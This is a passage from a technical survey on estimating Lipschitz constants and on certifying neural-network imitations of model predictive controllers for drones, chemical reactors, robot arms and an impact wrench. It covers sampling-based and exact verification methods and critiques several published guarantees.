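3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded maxima. Its upper end, γ, is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
4. Add a margin to γ that depends on the standard error of the fit and the chosen confidence level.

Extreme value theory justifies the choice of the reverse Weibull distribution. As the batches grow, the suitably scaled maxima can approach only three types of distribution, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for slopes w below γ, where γ is the upper end, α sets the width and β sets the shape.

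For a²/20 without the bump, the method works well. The slope between two actions is their sum divided by 20, and with 100 pairs per batch, the largest slopes from each batch closely follow a reverse Weibull distribution with γ = 1, β = 2 and α = 0.07. They average about 0.94, and the fit extrapolates to 1.

Suppose we draw 50 batches of 100 pairs for the function with the bump. A pair can show a slope above 50 only if one action is on the bump and the other is within about 0.01 of it. The probability that any of the 5,000 pairs meets this condition is at most about 2%, so in nearly every experiment the method has to extrapolate from slopes less than half the true maximum.

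The 95% confidence level covers the error of fitting γ to a limited number of maxima, provided that they follow a reverse Weibull distribution. It does not mean that such a bump is only 5% likely. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* notes that the stated probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. It also checks the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the fitted distribution with the observed maxima. The test can reveal a poor fit, for example when a jump in the dynamics makes the slopes unbounded, but it cannot detect a steep region that all the sampled pairs missed.

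The samples must also be independent. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests drawing the pairs from a fixed set of recorded transitions. Batches drawn from such a set cannot contain a steeper slope than the steepest one in the recordings, no matter how many we draw, and a robot's recordings cover mostly the states its controller tends to steer it into.

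Sampling only pairs of nearby points makes narrow steep regions easier to detect. *Spatiotemporal Tubes based Control of Unknown Multi-Agent Systems for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks* (2025) does this for time-varying limits on robots' states. Its estimate converges to the true constant only as the spacing goes to zero and the number of samples goes to infinity.

### How many samples a good estimate needs

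Huang proves how hard the problem is even for well-behaved functions. Take a function of d inputs, each between 0 and M, with one output and no noise. Suppose its second derivatives are at most K in absolute value, which rules out the bump because of its corners. Any method that always estimates the Euclidean Lipschitz constant to within ε needs at least

(MK / 20ε)ᵈ

samples. The product MK limits how much the slope can vary over the range of one input. For an accuracy of 1% of MK, the formula gives 5ᵈ. That is only 125 for the drone, with its height, speed and thrust. An arm with seven joints has seven angles, seven velocities and seven motor commands, so d is 21 and the minimum is about 5 × 10¹⁴.

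Noise increases the number of samples needed. With Gaussian noise and uniform random samples, that number grows like log(MK/ε)/εᵈ⁺⁴ as ε shrinks. For the drone's three inputs, halving the error takes more than 128 times as many samples, compared with 8 times in the noiseless bound. Huang's algorithm divides the region into cells, fits a plane to the data in each and takes the steepest slope as its estimate. It achieves these rates, and no method can beat them in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

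An earlier worst-case analysis in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) also depends exponentially on the dimension. More recent work proves convergence but does not remove this dependence. Keslin proves that a lower confidence bound approaches the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows. He suggests lowering the confidence level so that the bound exceeds the true constant more often, but his theorem does not establish how often it will. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) estimates a Lipschitz constant for the probability density of the next state and shows that the estimate converges with high probability. Bounding the remaining error precisely would require a further guarantee about third derivatives.

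A known limit on curvature can turn the largest measured slope, which is a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant L, into an upper bound. If the slope changes by at most κ per unit of distance, and every point of the region is within q of a point where we measured the slope, then L is at most the largest measured slope plus κq. For a²/20, κ is 0.1. With 1,000 evenly spaced actions, q is 0.005 and the bound is 1.0005. But data alone can't prove a value of κ, just as it can't prove a value of L, so κ has to come from knowledge of the physics.

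### Bounds for neural networks

If the function is a neural network, we have its equations, so we can prove a bound without sampling. A standard network alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function to each component, often the ReLU, max(0, x). The ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product of the norms of the weight matrices is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

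This product can be far larger than the true constant. For example, the function |a| can be written as a small network, max(0, a) + max(0, −a). Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product is 2, although the true constant is 1. Ten copies in a row still compute |a|, but the product is 1,024. The product combines the most that each layer can stretch its input, but those maximums never occur together here because only one of the two ReLUs in each copy is active at a time.

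LipSDP gives tighter bounds by analyzing the layers together. For any two inputs, the change in a ReLU's output is between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. LipSDP turns these limits into constraints and uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices, to find the smallest constant it can prove from them. LipMIP instead uses integer programming to search over which ReLUs are on or off, and can find the exact constant for a region. Computing a tight bound is NP-hard in general, as Huang notes, so exact methods become slow as networks grow.

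Nazarov and colleagues compared LipMIP and LipSDP with a sampling method that takes the largest Jacobian norm it finds. With a 60-second limit on untrained networks of 64 neurons per layer, LipMIP could handle 3 hidden layers, LipSDP 9 and sampling 11. On one network trained to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, LipSDP's bound was at least 356% above the sampled value. The exact constant for that network was unknown, and sampling gives a lower estimate of it, so LipSDP's error may be smaller than this gap.

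Local bounds are often tighter than global ones. Verification tools can compute the range of each ReLU's input over a small region. If the input cannot change sign there, the ReLU is always on or always off, which leaves fewer cases to consider. In the network for |a|, if a is between 1 and 2, one ReLU is always on and the other is always off, so the constant is exactly 1.

These methods are useful when the network is a policy, because they limit how much an error in the state can change its action. When the network is a model of the robot, they bound the model's response but don't give the robot's own L_a and L_s.

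### Using the model's constant for the world's

A paper on traffic control takes exactly this step. Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to control the lights at 16 simulated intersections. A world model, a network that predicts the next state, lets the agent check whether an action should reduce a learned measure of congestion. Their safety theorem requires the world model's relative error to be below

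ε\* = c / (L (1 + J)).

L is an upper bound on the slope of the congestion measure, and c depends on how much slack the designers allow and how badly the constraints are violated on average. The proof uses J, the norm of the dynamics' Jacobian, to convert a relative error into an absolute one. This step relies on the assumption that the next state is at most 1 + J times as large as the current one.

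J should describe the real traffic, or here the simulator. Because this Jacobian is unavailable, the proof uses the world model's as a proxy. With J = 1.23 and L = 2.41, the threshold is 0.089, and the measured error of 0.074 is below it, so the test passes. But if the true J were above about 1.68, the threshold would fall below 0.074 and the test would fail. The proof does not bound the difference between the two Jacobians.

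The training method makes the proxy especially doubtful. Chandra and colleagues limit the norm of each layer's weights, which keeps the world model's Jacobian small even if the real traffic responds abruptly. They describe the resulting bounds as practical rather than formally certified. A model that is too smooth may predict worse, which would raise the measured error, but that error is only an average over held-out transitions. The derivation also divides the threshold by the average size of the state, a factor the theorem omits. If that size were 2, the derivation's threshold would be half the theorem's.

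At simulated intersections, the controller avoided all constraint violations in 95.2% of episodes, compared with 69% for a standard reinforcement learning method. This result does not depend on the theorem.

As we saw with corrections to a policy's actions, a model that predicts states well can still have the wrong slope. If the model's error is 0.001 sin(10,000a), every prediction is within 0.001 of the truth, but the error's slope reaches 10. To get from the model's constant to the world's, we need a Lipschitz constant for the error itself. Writing g for the model, the triangle inequality gives

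L_f ≤ L_g + L_(f−g).

LipSDP or a similar method can prove a value for L_g. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* estimates L_(f−g) from data by the extreme-value method, so that estimate can still be too low. If the model captures most of the robot's response, L_(f−g) is small compared with L_g, and underestimating it by half causes a much smaller error than underestimating L_f by half.

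## How can a learned controller be tested against an error budget before deployment?

Model predictive control is often too slow to run on a robot because it solves an optimization problem at every step. A neural network that imitates it can compute an action in milliseconds, but its actions will differ slightly from the original controller's. If the original controller can tolerate action errors up to η, that difference only has to stay within this error budget.

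Hertneck and colleagues built a procedure on this idea. They write the network's action as the MPC's action plus a disturbance of size at most η, which shifts the next state by at most L_a η. An engineer designs the MPC to withstand any shift of that size, trains a network to imitate it, and tests whether the network's actions stay within η of the MPC's.

### Leaving room for errors in the plan

An MPC plans many steps ahead and keeps the planned states within limits, such as a maximum speed. If the plan reaches a limit, a small error can push the robot past it. A robust MPC therefore plans with stricter limits than the robot has to obey, which engineers call constraint tightening.

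Suppose the drone's speed must stay below 5 m/s in either direction, its thrust must stay between −30 and 30 N, and the network's thrust may be off by up to 3 N. We look only at the speed and ignore drag. The error changes the next speed by up to 0.15 m/s. With the speed feedback from earlier, which adds 4 N for every metre per second the drone is too slow, an existing speed error shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step. The plan therefore needs a speed margin k steps ahead of

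0.15 (1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8ᵏ⁻¹) = 0.75 (1 − 0.8ᵏ).

The plan also needs a thrust margin of 3 N for the network's error, plus 4 N for the feedback for every metre per second of speed margin.

| Steps ahead | Speed margin (m/s) | Highest planned speed (m/s) | Highest planned thrust (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 4.85 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 4.73 | 25.9 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 25.0 |
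| very many | 0.75 | 4.25 | 24 |

To see why these margins are enough, suppose the MPC has a valid plan and the network's error makes the drone 0.15 m/s too fast. At the next step, the MPC can get a new valid plan by adding the feedback correction to the old one. The speed k steps into the corrected plan differs from the old plan's by 0.15 × 0.8ᵏ. For that same moment, the old plan included the margin for k + 1 steps ahead, while the new plan needs only the margin for k steps. The two margins differ by exactly 0.15 × 0.8ᵏ, so the corrected plan is valid. The MPC may find a better plan, but this one is always available. Only the proof uses the feedback rule, so the drone never has to run it.

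The old plan is also one step too short by then, so Hertneck and colleagues require every plan to end in a terminal set, a small region around the target where a simple backup controller keeps the robot within its limits. The backup controller supplies the missing step. The terminal set must also be robust because the push shifts the end of the plan.

### The same margins for nonlinear dynamics

For nonlinear dynamics, Hertneck and colleagues assume local incremental stabilizability, which means that some feedback rule can pull any two nearby trajectories together. They measure how far a state x is from a planned state z with a function V that behaves like a squared distance:

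c_l ‖x − z‖² ≤ V(x, z) ≤ c_u ‖x − z‖².

The feedback correction is at most k_max ‖x − z‖, and it multiplies V by at most ρ < 1 at each step. This only has to hold while V is below some limit V_max, so the initial push must be small enough that L_a η ≤ √(V_max/c_u).

Since V is like a squared distance, distances shrink by about √ρ per step. The plan gives up a share m_k of the permitted range k steps ahead, where

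m_k = m₁ (1 − ρ^(k/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2)), with m₁ = η L_a √(c_u/c_l) max{‖H‖, ‖L_t‖ k_max}.

The matrices H and L_t describe the limits on the state and on the action (after reserving η), scaled so that narrower limits give larger norms. For the drone, c_l and c_u are 1, √ρ is 0.8 and ‖H‖ is 1/5, so m₁ is 3%, or the 0.15 m/s in the table. The share never exceeds m₁/(1 − √ρ), no matter how far ahead the MPC plans.

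### A chemical reactor

Hertneck and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated chemical reactor, a standard test problem. The reactor has two state variables, concentration and temperature, and one action, coolant flow. All quantities except time are dimensionless. The controller has to hold the reactor at an equilibrium that is unstable without control.

The coolant flow u affects only the temperature T. In a time step of 0.1 s, it lowers T by

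0.1 × 0.117 × u × (T − 0.3816).

The target temperature is 0.6519 and the permitted deviation is 0.2, so T − 0.3816 is at most 0.4703. The action constant is therefore 0.1 × 0.117 × 0.4703 = 0.0055. This constant holds for errors of any size because u enters the equation linearly.

They chose η = 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the coolant's range from 0 to 2. An error of this size changes the next temperature by at most 0.000028. The margins still become large, because ρ is 0.9913 and distances shrink by only about 0.4% per step. They remove 0.22% of the permitted range one step ahead and about 27% at the end of the 180-step horizon, and would remove about half if the horizon were unlimited. These figures come from a sharper version of the formula, which bounds the feedback correction directly in terms of V. The general formula would have removed more than 80% of the range by step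 180.

The condition on V_max would have allowed a budget of 1.29, but the terminal set requires a much smaller η. In a student thesis that describes the method at greater length, Hertneck (2018) checks that the terminal set can absorb the shift in the plan's endpoint, and reports a value of 2.94 × 10⁻⁶, below the limit of 3.19 × 10⁻⁶. But the thesis's own formula and constants give about 5.8 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the limit. Omitting a factor of 2 from the formula's second term reproduces the reported value. With that factor included and the other constants unchanged, the check succeeds only for η up to about 0.0028. The published design therefore needs a smaller budget, a longer horizon or a less conservative check before the theorem applies to it. A smaller budget may well be achievable, since the trained network's error was below 0.0001 at most of the training points Hertneck examined.

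### An allowed error of 10⁻⁴¹

Older designs compute the margins from the state constant alone, without any feedback correction. Pin, Pellegrino and colleagues developed one such design for approximate controllers in *Approximate Model Predictive Control Laws for Constrained Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems* (2013). Hertneck and colleagues remark that it would allow an action error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on the reactor.

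Suppose the dynamics have Lipschitz constants L_s in the state and L_a in the action. Over a plan of N steps, a disturbance to the state can grow by a factor of L_sᴺ⁻¹. If the end of the plan may shift by at most d, the disturbance must be at most d/L_sᴺ⁻¹, and the controller's action error at most d/(L_a L_sᴺ⁻¹). *Robust nonlinear receding horizon control with constraint tightening* (Pin, 2009) builds approximate controllers on model predictive control with tightened constraints, and *Robust Receding-Horizon Control of Nonlinear Systems with State Dependent Uncertainties* (Pin, Magni and colleagues) gives a condition for this kind of tightening.

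The Euclidean norm of the reactor's Jacobian reaches its maximum of about 1.303 at the highest permitted temperature and concentration with the coolant off. Over 179 steps, that gives a growth factor of about 4 × 10²⁰. Even if d were 0.2, the full permitted deviation, the action error could be at most about 10⁻¹⁹.

Growth over the horizon therefore accounts for only about half of the 41 orders of magnitude. For growth alone to produce 10⁻⁴¹, the state constant would have to be about 1.7, which is the square of 1.303. A missing square root in the norm would explain the number, but a stricter condition in the 2013 design might too. Neither explanation changes the practical conclusion, because 10⁻¹⁹ is already smaller than the double-precision rounding error for a coolant flow near 1. With the feedback correction, by contrast, the margin never exceeds about 230 times its first-step value.

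### Testing whole trajectories

Once the MPC is robust, the network's error has to stay within the budget. Alsmeier and colleagues prove that it does for every state in the region, based on how densely the training data cover that region. Hertneck and colleagues instead test a random sample and draw a statistical conclusion.

They solved the MPC problem on a fine grid of states, which gave 1.6 million feasible training examples. They then fitted a small network with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 neurons to these examples. For each test, they drew a random starting state and simulated the reactor with the network in control until it reached the terminal set. At every state on the trajectory, they solved the MPC problem and compared its action with the network's. A trajectory passed only if the difference was at most η at every state.

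Testing whole trajectories checks the network on the states it steers the reactor into, which are the ones that matter. Testing individual states from the training grid would be easier, but the network could pass nearly all of them and still exceed the budget somewhere on most trajectories. Trajectories from independent starting states can also count as separate random samples, unlike successive states of one trajectory, which depend on each other.

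Let μ be the true probability that a trajectory passes and μ̃ the share that passed among p tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, with confidence at least 1 − α,

μ ≥ μ̃ − √(ln(2/α) / (2p)).

Of 34,980 trajectories, 99.87% passed. For α = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.0087, so with 99% confidence, at least 99% of trajectories from random starting states stay within the budget. If the MPC tolerates that budget, these trajectories are also stable and within all limits. Some of the others may be safe too, because exceeding η does not always cause harm.

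The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. Afterwards, the network needed 3 ms to choose an action, compared with 0.71 s for the MPC. Since the reactor's time step is 0.1 s, the network is fast enough to control the reactor, but this implementation of the MPC is not.

### Getting more from the same number of tests

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any random quantity between 0 and 1, so its bound is loose when nearly every test passes. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (Karg, Alamo and Lucia, 2019) uses the binomial distribution instead. If a controller failed on more than 1% of trajectories, the probability of seeing no failures in N tests would be less than 0.99ᴺ. This drops below 1% at N = 459, so 459 tests without a failure are enough to claim 99% success with 99% confidence, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires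 about 26,500. For the reactor, where about 45 trajectories failed, the binomial calculation raises the guaranteed success rate from 99% to about 99.8%.

Karg and colleagues also correct for testing several controllers. An inadequate network can have up to a 1% chance of passing a test at 99% confidence. If an engineer tests ten such networks and uses any that passes, the chance of accepting a bad one can be close to 10%. Limiting the chance to 0.1% per test keeps the total at or below 1%, and raises the number of failure-free trajectories required from 459 to only 688. Hertneck and colleagues make no such correction, although their procedure adds trajectories until the test succeeds and retrains the network if it never does.

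A test can also directly measure the outcome of interest, such as the largest violation of any limit during a run. Karg and colleagues allow such measures, so a network that exceeds η harmlessly can still pass. The resulting guarantee covers only the simulated time span, but in the reactor test it extends further because the backup controller can take over in the terminal set.

### A robot arm

The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes the method of Hertneck and colleagues as the only framework of its kind that several studies had used. One of these studies, *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2020), applied it to a real robot, controlling the four joints of a KUKA LBR4+ arm that determine the position of its hand. The state is four joint angles and four velocities, and the actions are joint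 accelerations, which the arm's built-in controllers carry out imperfectly.

In the arm's recorded motion, the next state differed from the model's prediction by at most 0.06, and the MPC was designed to tolerate a difference of 0.1. That limit comes from applying a safety factor to the largest observed difference, so it isn't a proved bound. The robust MPC itself, without a network, computed a new plan every 400 ms. In thousands of runs, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle.

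Nubert and colleagues then changed the test so that the network and the model share one error budget. If the MPC tolerates an error of up to w in the next state, and the model can be wrong by up to w_model, the network may add at most w − w_model. To measure the network's part, they use the model to compute the next state under the network's action and under the MPC's action, and measure the distance between the two with √V. If this distance is at most w − w_model, the total error is at most w by the triangle inequality. The model error w_model plays the same role as δ in the one-step bound.

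This test doesn't need L_a. Action errors that barely move the arm use little of the error budget, whereas a test based on L_a treats every error as if it had the worst possible effect.

For the network, they designed a new MPC with a time step of 40 ms and kept only one collision constraint, that the arm must not hit itself. The controller then has eleven inputs, eight for the state and three for the target position. A grid as fine as the reactor's, with 1,600 values per input, would need about 10³⁵ points. They used about 50 million samples and a network with about 5 million parameters. The network chose an action within 1 ms, about 200 times faster than the MPC, and the arm responded to changes within 40 ms instead of 400 to 800 ms.

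The network met the criterion at only about 90% of the sampled points. If failures were independent from step to step, about 0.5% of trajectories lasting 50 steps, or two seconds, would meet it at every step. Failures probably cluster, so the real share may be higher, but Nubert and colleagues left a high-probability guarantee for whole trajectories to future work. They saw no failures in their reported experiments with the network, but it sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits, which they attribute mainly to strong feedback combined with measurement noise.

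### An impact wrench

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) applied the test over whole trajectories to a power tool whose spring-driven hammer strikes an anvil up to 40 times per second. The controller has to set the motor torque every millisecond. On a desktop processor, the MPC took 116 ms on average and the network took 0.24 ms.

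The model covers only the motion between impacts, because the hammer's velocity after an impact is too hard to predict. After each impact, the controller starts again from the estimated state, so no bound has to hold across the jump in velocity.

The network's error stayed below 2% of the output range at every step in 97.99% of 35,000 simulated trajectories. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true share of such trajectories is at least 97.1% with 99% confidence, just above the required 97%.

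This result is weaker than the reactor's in one important respect, because nobody has shown that the wrench's MPC tolerates errors of 2%. The MPC does not tighten its constraints, and it treats the limit on the hammer's position as soft, so it may violate the limit in exchange for a penalty. The 97.1% therefore bounds how often the network stays close to the MPC, not how often the hammer stays within its limit. In a separate simulation of 40 impacts, both the network and the MPC kept the hammer within the limit, while an older speed controller repeatedly violated it.

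On the real tool, the spring angle at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2. Benazet and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the model and the hardware, even though they had corrected the model with measured data. The hammer stayed within its limit under both the network and the speed controller because the load was only moderate, so the experiment is weak evidence that the network makes the tool safer.

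### Starting states, model errors and the remaining failures

The guarantee applies to starting states drawn from the same distribution as in the test. Hertneck and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from all feasible states. Suppose 1% of these states lead to failed trajectories, and all of that 1% lie in one corner of the region. A reactor that restarts from those failing states half the time would exceed the budget in half its runs. If no set of starting states is more than five times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most five times as high, or 5%.

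Changes during a run can also limit what a test covers. Nubert and colleagues define their test for a target that stays fixed throughout each trajectory, but the target moved for much of their hardware experiment, so even a successful test would not have directly covered that experiment.

An error in the model can make the guarantee wrong without changing the test results. The reactor test compares the network's action with the MPC's and doesn't use the action constant L_a. If the true L_a were twice the design value, the same number of trajectories would pass, but a network that used its whole budget could push the state twice as far as the margins allow. If the model is wrong, the simulated reactor would also visit different states from the real one. Karg and colleagues draw uncertain parameters and disturbances at random for each simulated run, which accounts for such errors if the distributions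 are known.

A 99% success rate leaves up to 1% of trajectories without a guarantee. If a robot makes 100 independent runs, the probability that all stay within the budget could be as low as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Engineers can collect more training data around the starting states of failed tests, but starting states they did not sample may fail too.

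## Can the error budget be proved for every state instead of sampled?

A test on random trajectories can miss a state where the network's error exceeds the budget. To rule out such states, we can use Lipschitz constants to bound the error between the states we checked. If the MPC and the network agree at a training state and both change slowly around it, they can't disagree much nearby.

Write π_MPC(s) and π_NN(s) for the actions that the two controllers choose in state s, and let s\* be the nearest training state. By the triangle inequality,

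‖π_MPC(s) − π_NN(s)‖ ≤ ‖π_MPC(s) − π_MPC(s\*)‖ + ‖π_MPC(s\*) − π_NN(s\*)‖ + ‖π_NN(s\*) − π_NN(s)‖.

The middle term is the network's error at a training state, which is at most the largest training error, ε_train. Let L_MPC and L_NN be the Lipschitz constants of the two controllers in the state, and let the coverage radius q be the largest distance from any state in the region to its nearest training state. Then

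‖π_MPC(s) − π_NN(s)‖ ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN) q + ε_train.

The constants add up because the two controllers may move in opposite directions. To keep the error within the budget η, the training states must be dense enough that

q ≤ (η − ε_train)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

Alsmeier and colleagues turn this bound into a design procedure:

1. Choose an error budget η and a smaller training error ε_train.
2. Design an MPC that tolerates action errors up to η.
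3. Set values for L_MPC and L_NN, and find the region in which the MPC always has a valid plan despite these errors.
4. Compute q and fill the region with training states at that density.
5. Solve the MPC problem at every training state and train the network on the results.
6. Check that the network meets ε_train and L_NN, and retrain it if it doesn't.

A larger budget allows fewer training states, but it also forces the MPC to stay further from its limits.

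The training program can enforce the limit L_NN on the network's Lipschitz constant. After each update, it computes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is a proved upper bound on the network's constant. If the product exceeds L_NN, the program shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor. With four matrices and a product twice the limit, that factor is 0.84.

### A reactor with four concentrations

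The main test is a simulated chemical reactor, different from the one Hertneck and colleagues used. Its state is the concentrations of four substances, A to D, each of which must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 mol/L. The action is the concentration of A in the feed, between 1 and 1.5 mol/L. The error budget is 0.05, a tenth of the action's range. Since L_a is 0.05, an error that large in the network's action shifts the next state by at most 0.0025.

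With L_MPC = 3.1531, L_NN = 3.5 and a training error of 0.01, the coverage radius is 0.04/6.6531, or about 0.0060. Covering the region took 6,417,883 training states. At the MPC's average of 20.7 ms per solution, computing all the actions takes about 37 hours on one processor thread.

The trained network's largest training error was 0.0014, which is lower than required, so the coverage bound gives 0.041 instead of 0.05. Alsmeier and colleagues ran the network in closed loop from 100 starting states for 160 steps each. The largest error was 0.00086, almost 50 times smaller than the bound, and every concentration stayed within its limits. The network took 0.59 ms per action, about 35 times less than the MPC, but the MPC was already fast enough because the reactor's time step is half a minute.

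### Where the MPC's action jumps

The coverage bound needs a finite L_MPC, which an MPC doesn't always have. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a pillar. The optimal plan passes on the left if the robot is slightly left of centre and on the right if it is slightly right of centre, so two states a millimetre apart can lead to opposite steering commands.

An earlier version of the method, by Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, simply assumed a single Lipschitz constant for the whole region. The newer version requires one only around each state, and takes it from a theorem about optimization problems whose data change gradually. The theorem has three conditions on the constraints that the optimal plan just meets, which are called active:

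- None of the active constraints is redundant. Formally, their gradients are linearly independent.
- Each active constraint really holds the plan back, so relaxing it would lower the cost.
- The cost curves upwards in every direction that the active constraints leave open, so the plan is a strict local optimum.

Under these conditions, the same constraints stay active for all nearby states and the optimal action changes smoothly with the state, so the MPC is locally Lipschitz there.

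The conditions can fail harmlessly. If a controller increases its thrust command until it reaches the motor's limit, its action has a corner where the limit takes effect. The action is still continuous there, so the larger of the Lipschitz constants on the two sides works across the corner, unlike at the pillar, where no constant works.

Alsmeier and colleagues assume that the states where the conditions fail have zero volume, like a line in a plane. If random disturbances have a continuous distribution, the system lands exactly on such a state with probability zero. But a state just beside a jump can have its nearest training state on the other side. The guarantee therefore also requires every state to have a training state within q of it and in the same smooth region. They acknowledge that coverage alone does not ensure this, because the regions can have any shape and size.

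For the reactor, the successful fit is some evidence that the MPC's action has no large jumps. Neighbouring states on a grid with this coverage radius are about 0.006 apart, and over that distance the network's action can change by at most 3.5 × 0.006 = 0.021. The MPC's action is within 0.0014 of the network's at each training state, so the MPC's actions at neighbouring training states differ by at most 0.024. A larger jump could occur only in a region thin enough to fit between those states. For the robot at the pillar, the procedure would fail at step 6, because no network with a small Lipschitz constant can fit the jump.

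### What "certified" rests on

The value of L_MPC is an estimate, although the paper's title calls the approximation certified. Alsmeier and colleagues changed the state by 0.0001 at 10,000 points and took the largest slope they found, which can underestimate the true constant but not overestimate it. With the training error the network achieved, the budget of 0.05 still holds if L_MPC is as high as 4.59, about 45% above the estimate, but the procedure doesn't prove that L_MPC stays within that limit. The constants of the reactor's dynamics are also numerical estimates.

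The region of states from which the MPC always has a valid plan is also approximate, because they tested points on a grid and did not test the states between them. The grid had 21 values per concentration, and they kept 60,626 of its 194,481 points. Neighboring points are 0.02 apart, more than three times the coverage radius.

The backup controller must also be able to return the end of a plan to the terminal set in one step if errors shift it out. For the reactor, this set contains the states where a quadratic cost V is at most 0.10. With the published constants, the theorem's formula requires the controller to bring the state back from values of V up to at least 0.123. But if C and D are both too high, it can only lower V from 0.123 to about 0.105 in one step, because these substances take minutes to wash out and changing the feed of A barely affects them in half a minute.

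With the same terminal set and horizon, the formula would allow a budget of less than 0.04, which is below the 0.041 that the training data support. The paper's drone example misses the condition by more, since its budget is 3 N and the formula allows at most about 0.4 N. The formula is conservative, so both controllers may still be safe, but the theorem does not cover the designs as published.

The simulations can't fill these gaps. Even if all 100 starting states had been chosen at random, 100 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that at least 97% of runs succeed.

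### Why a robot arm needs too many samples

The number of training states needed to maintain a fixed coverage radius grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Halving q multiplies the number of training states by about 16 in four dimensions and by about 16,000 in fourteen.

A seven-joint arm has fourteen state variables. Suppose we scale each of them to a range of 0.4, as in the reactor, and keep the reactor's coverage radius q. The table shows how many training states a cubic grid needs to cover the whole box, and a lower bound for any arrangement. The lower bound comes from comparing volumes, since the balls of radius q around the training states must together cover the box.

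| State variables | Cubic grid | Minimum for any arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,200 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 20 million | 4 million |
| 6 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 8 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| 14 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁵ |

At 20.7 ms per solution, computing even the minimum number of solutions for the arm would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years on one thread. A billion training states would still leave a coverage radius of at least 0.094. With the reactor's constants, that radius would make the error bound at least 0.63, which is more than the whole range of the action.

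Smaller Lipschitz constants help because they allow a larger q. In a 2024 paper, Alsmeier and colleagues trained a network to match the derivatives of the MPC's action as well as the action, and penalized large weights. On a simulated pendulum, this lowered the network's Lipschitz constant from 384 to 208 and its largest training error from 3.2 to 1.8 N·m. Both networks swung the pendulum up, but the one with the new training broke the pendulum's speed limit in 40% of the recorded states, and the other did so in 47%.

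The coverage bound was too large to be useful here. With only 350 training states, the coverage radius was at least 0.15, so the better network's constant alone contributed more than 30 N·m to the bound. That is three times the torque gravity exerts on the pendulum when horizontal. The MPC also had no margin for the network's errors.

Another way to use fewer samples is to cover only the states the controlled system reaches. Alsmeier and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Rose, Schaub and Findeisen that does this, but it uses random simulations to certify safety, so the guarantee again depends on sampling.

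### Calculating the largest error exactly

For linear systems, we can find the network's largest error without covering the region. If the dynamics and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, the MPC's action is piecewise affine, meaning that the state space divides into regions with flat boundaries and the action in each is a linear function plus a constant. A network with ReLU activations is also piecewise affine, so the difference between its output and the MPC's action is too.

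Suppose the state is a single number between −1 and 1. The MPC's action is −2s, cut off at −1 and 1, and the network's is −1.8s with the same cut-offs. The difference between the two actions is made of straight pieces, so it is largest in size at a corner or at an end of the range. The corners are at ±0.5 and ±0.556, and checking them and the two ends gives a maximum error of exactly 0.1, at ±0.5.

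In higher dimensions, there are too many corners to list. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) uses mixed-integer programming instead. Yes-or-no variables represent which ReLUs are on and which of the MPC's constraints are active, and the solver searches over their combinations for the largest error. The same approach gives the exact Lipschitz constants of the MPC and the error.

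They prove that if the largest error is below a threshold, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the target. To show that it reaches the target itself, they also require the error to have a small Lipschitz constant near the target, so that the error fades as the system approaches.

They tested the method on chains of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three inputs. The networks had 41 to 73 neurons, and finding the largest error took 13 seconds to 35 minutes on a laptop. All six networks met the condition on the largest error, and four also met the condition on the Lipschitz constant. The other two still performed almost as well as the MPC in simulation, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

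For eight state variables, the coverage argument would need at least 9 × 10¹³ training states under the assumptions in the table, while these networks learned from 20,000. The time needed for exact verification depends more on the number of inputs. Adding a second input to the two-mass system raised the time from 13 to 225 seconds. A later method by Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022) uses semidefinite programming to bound the difference between the network and MPC.

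Exact verification relies on the MPC being piecewise affine, and for nonlinear dynamics it generally isn't.

### Interpolating the MPC instead of training a network

A network's training error is known only after training. Kernel interpolation avoids this problem because it passes exactly through every sample. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two states are, and the interpolant is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the samples. For an MPC with one action, its error satisfies

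|π_MPC(s) − h(s)| ≤ P(s) √(‖π_MPC‖² − ‖h‖²).

Here h is the interpolant. P(s) is zero at the samples and grows between them, and we can calculate it from the positions of the samples alone. The norms under the square root measure how complicated each function is relative to the kernel.

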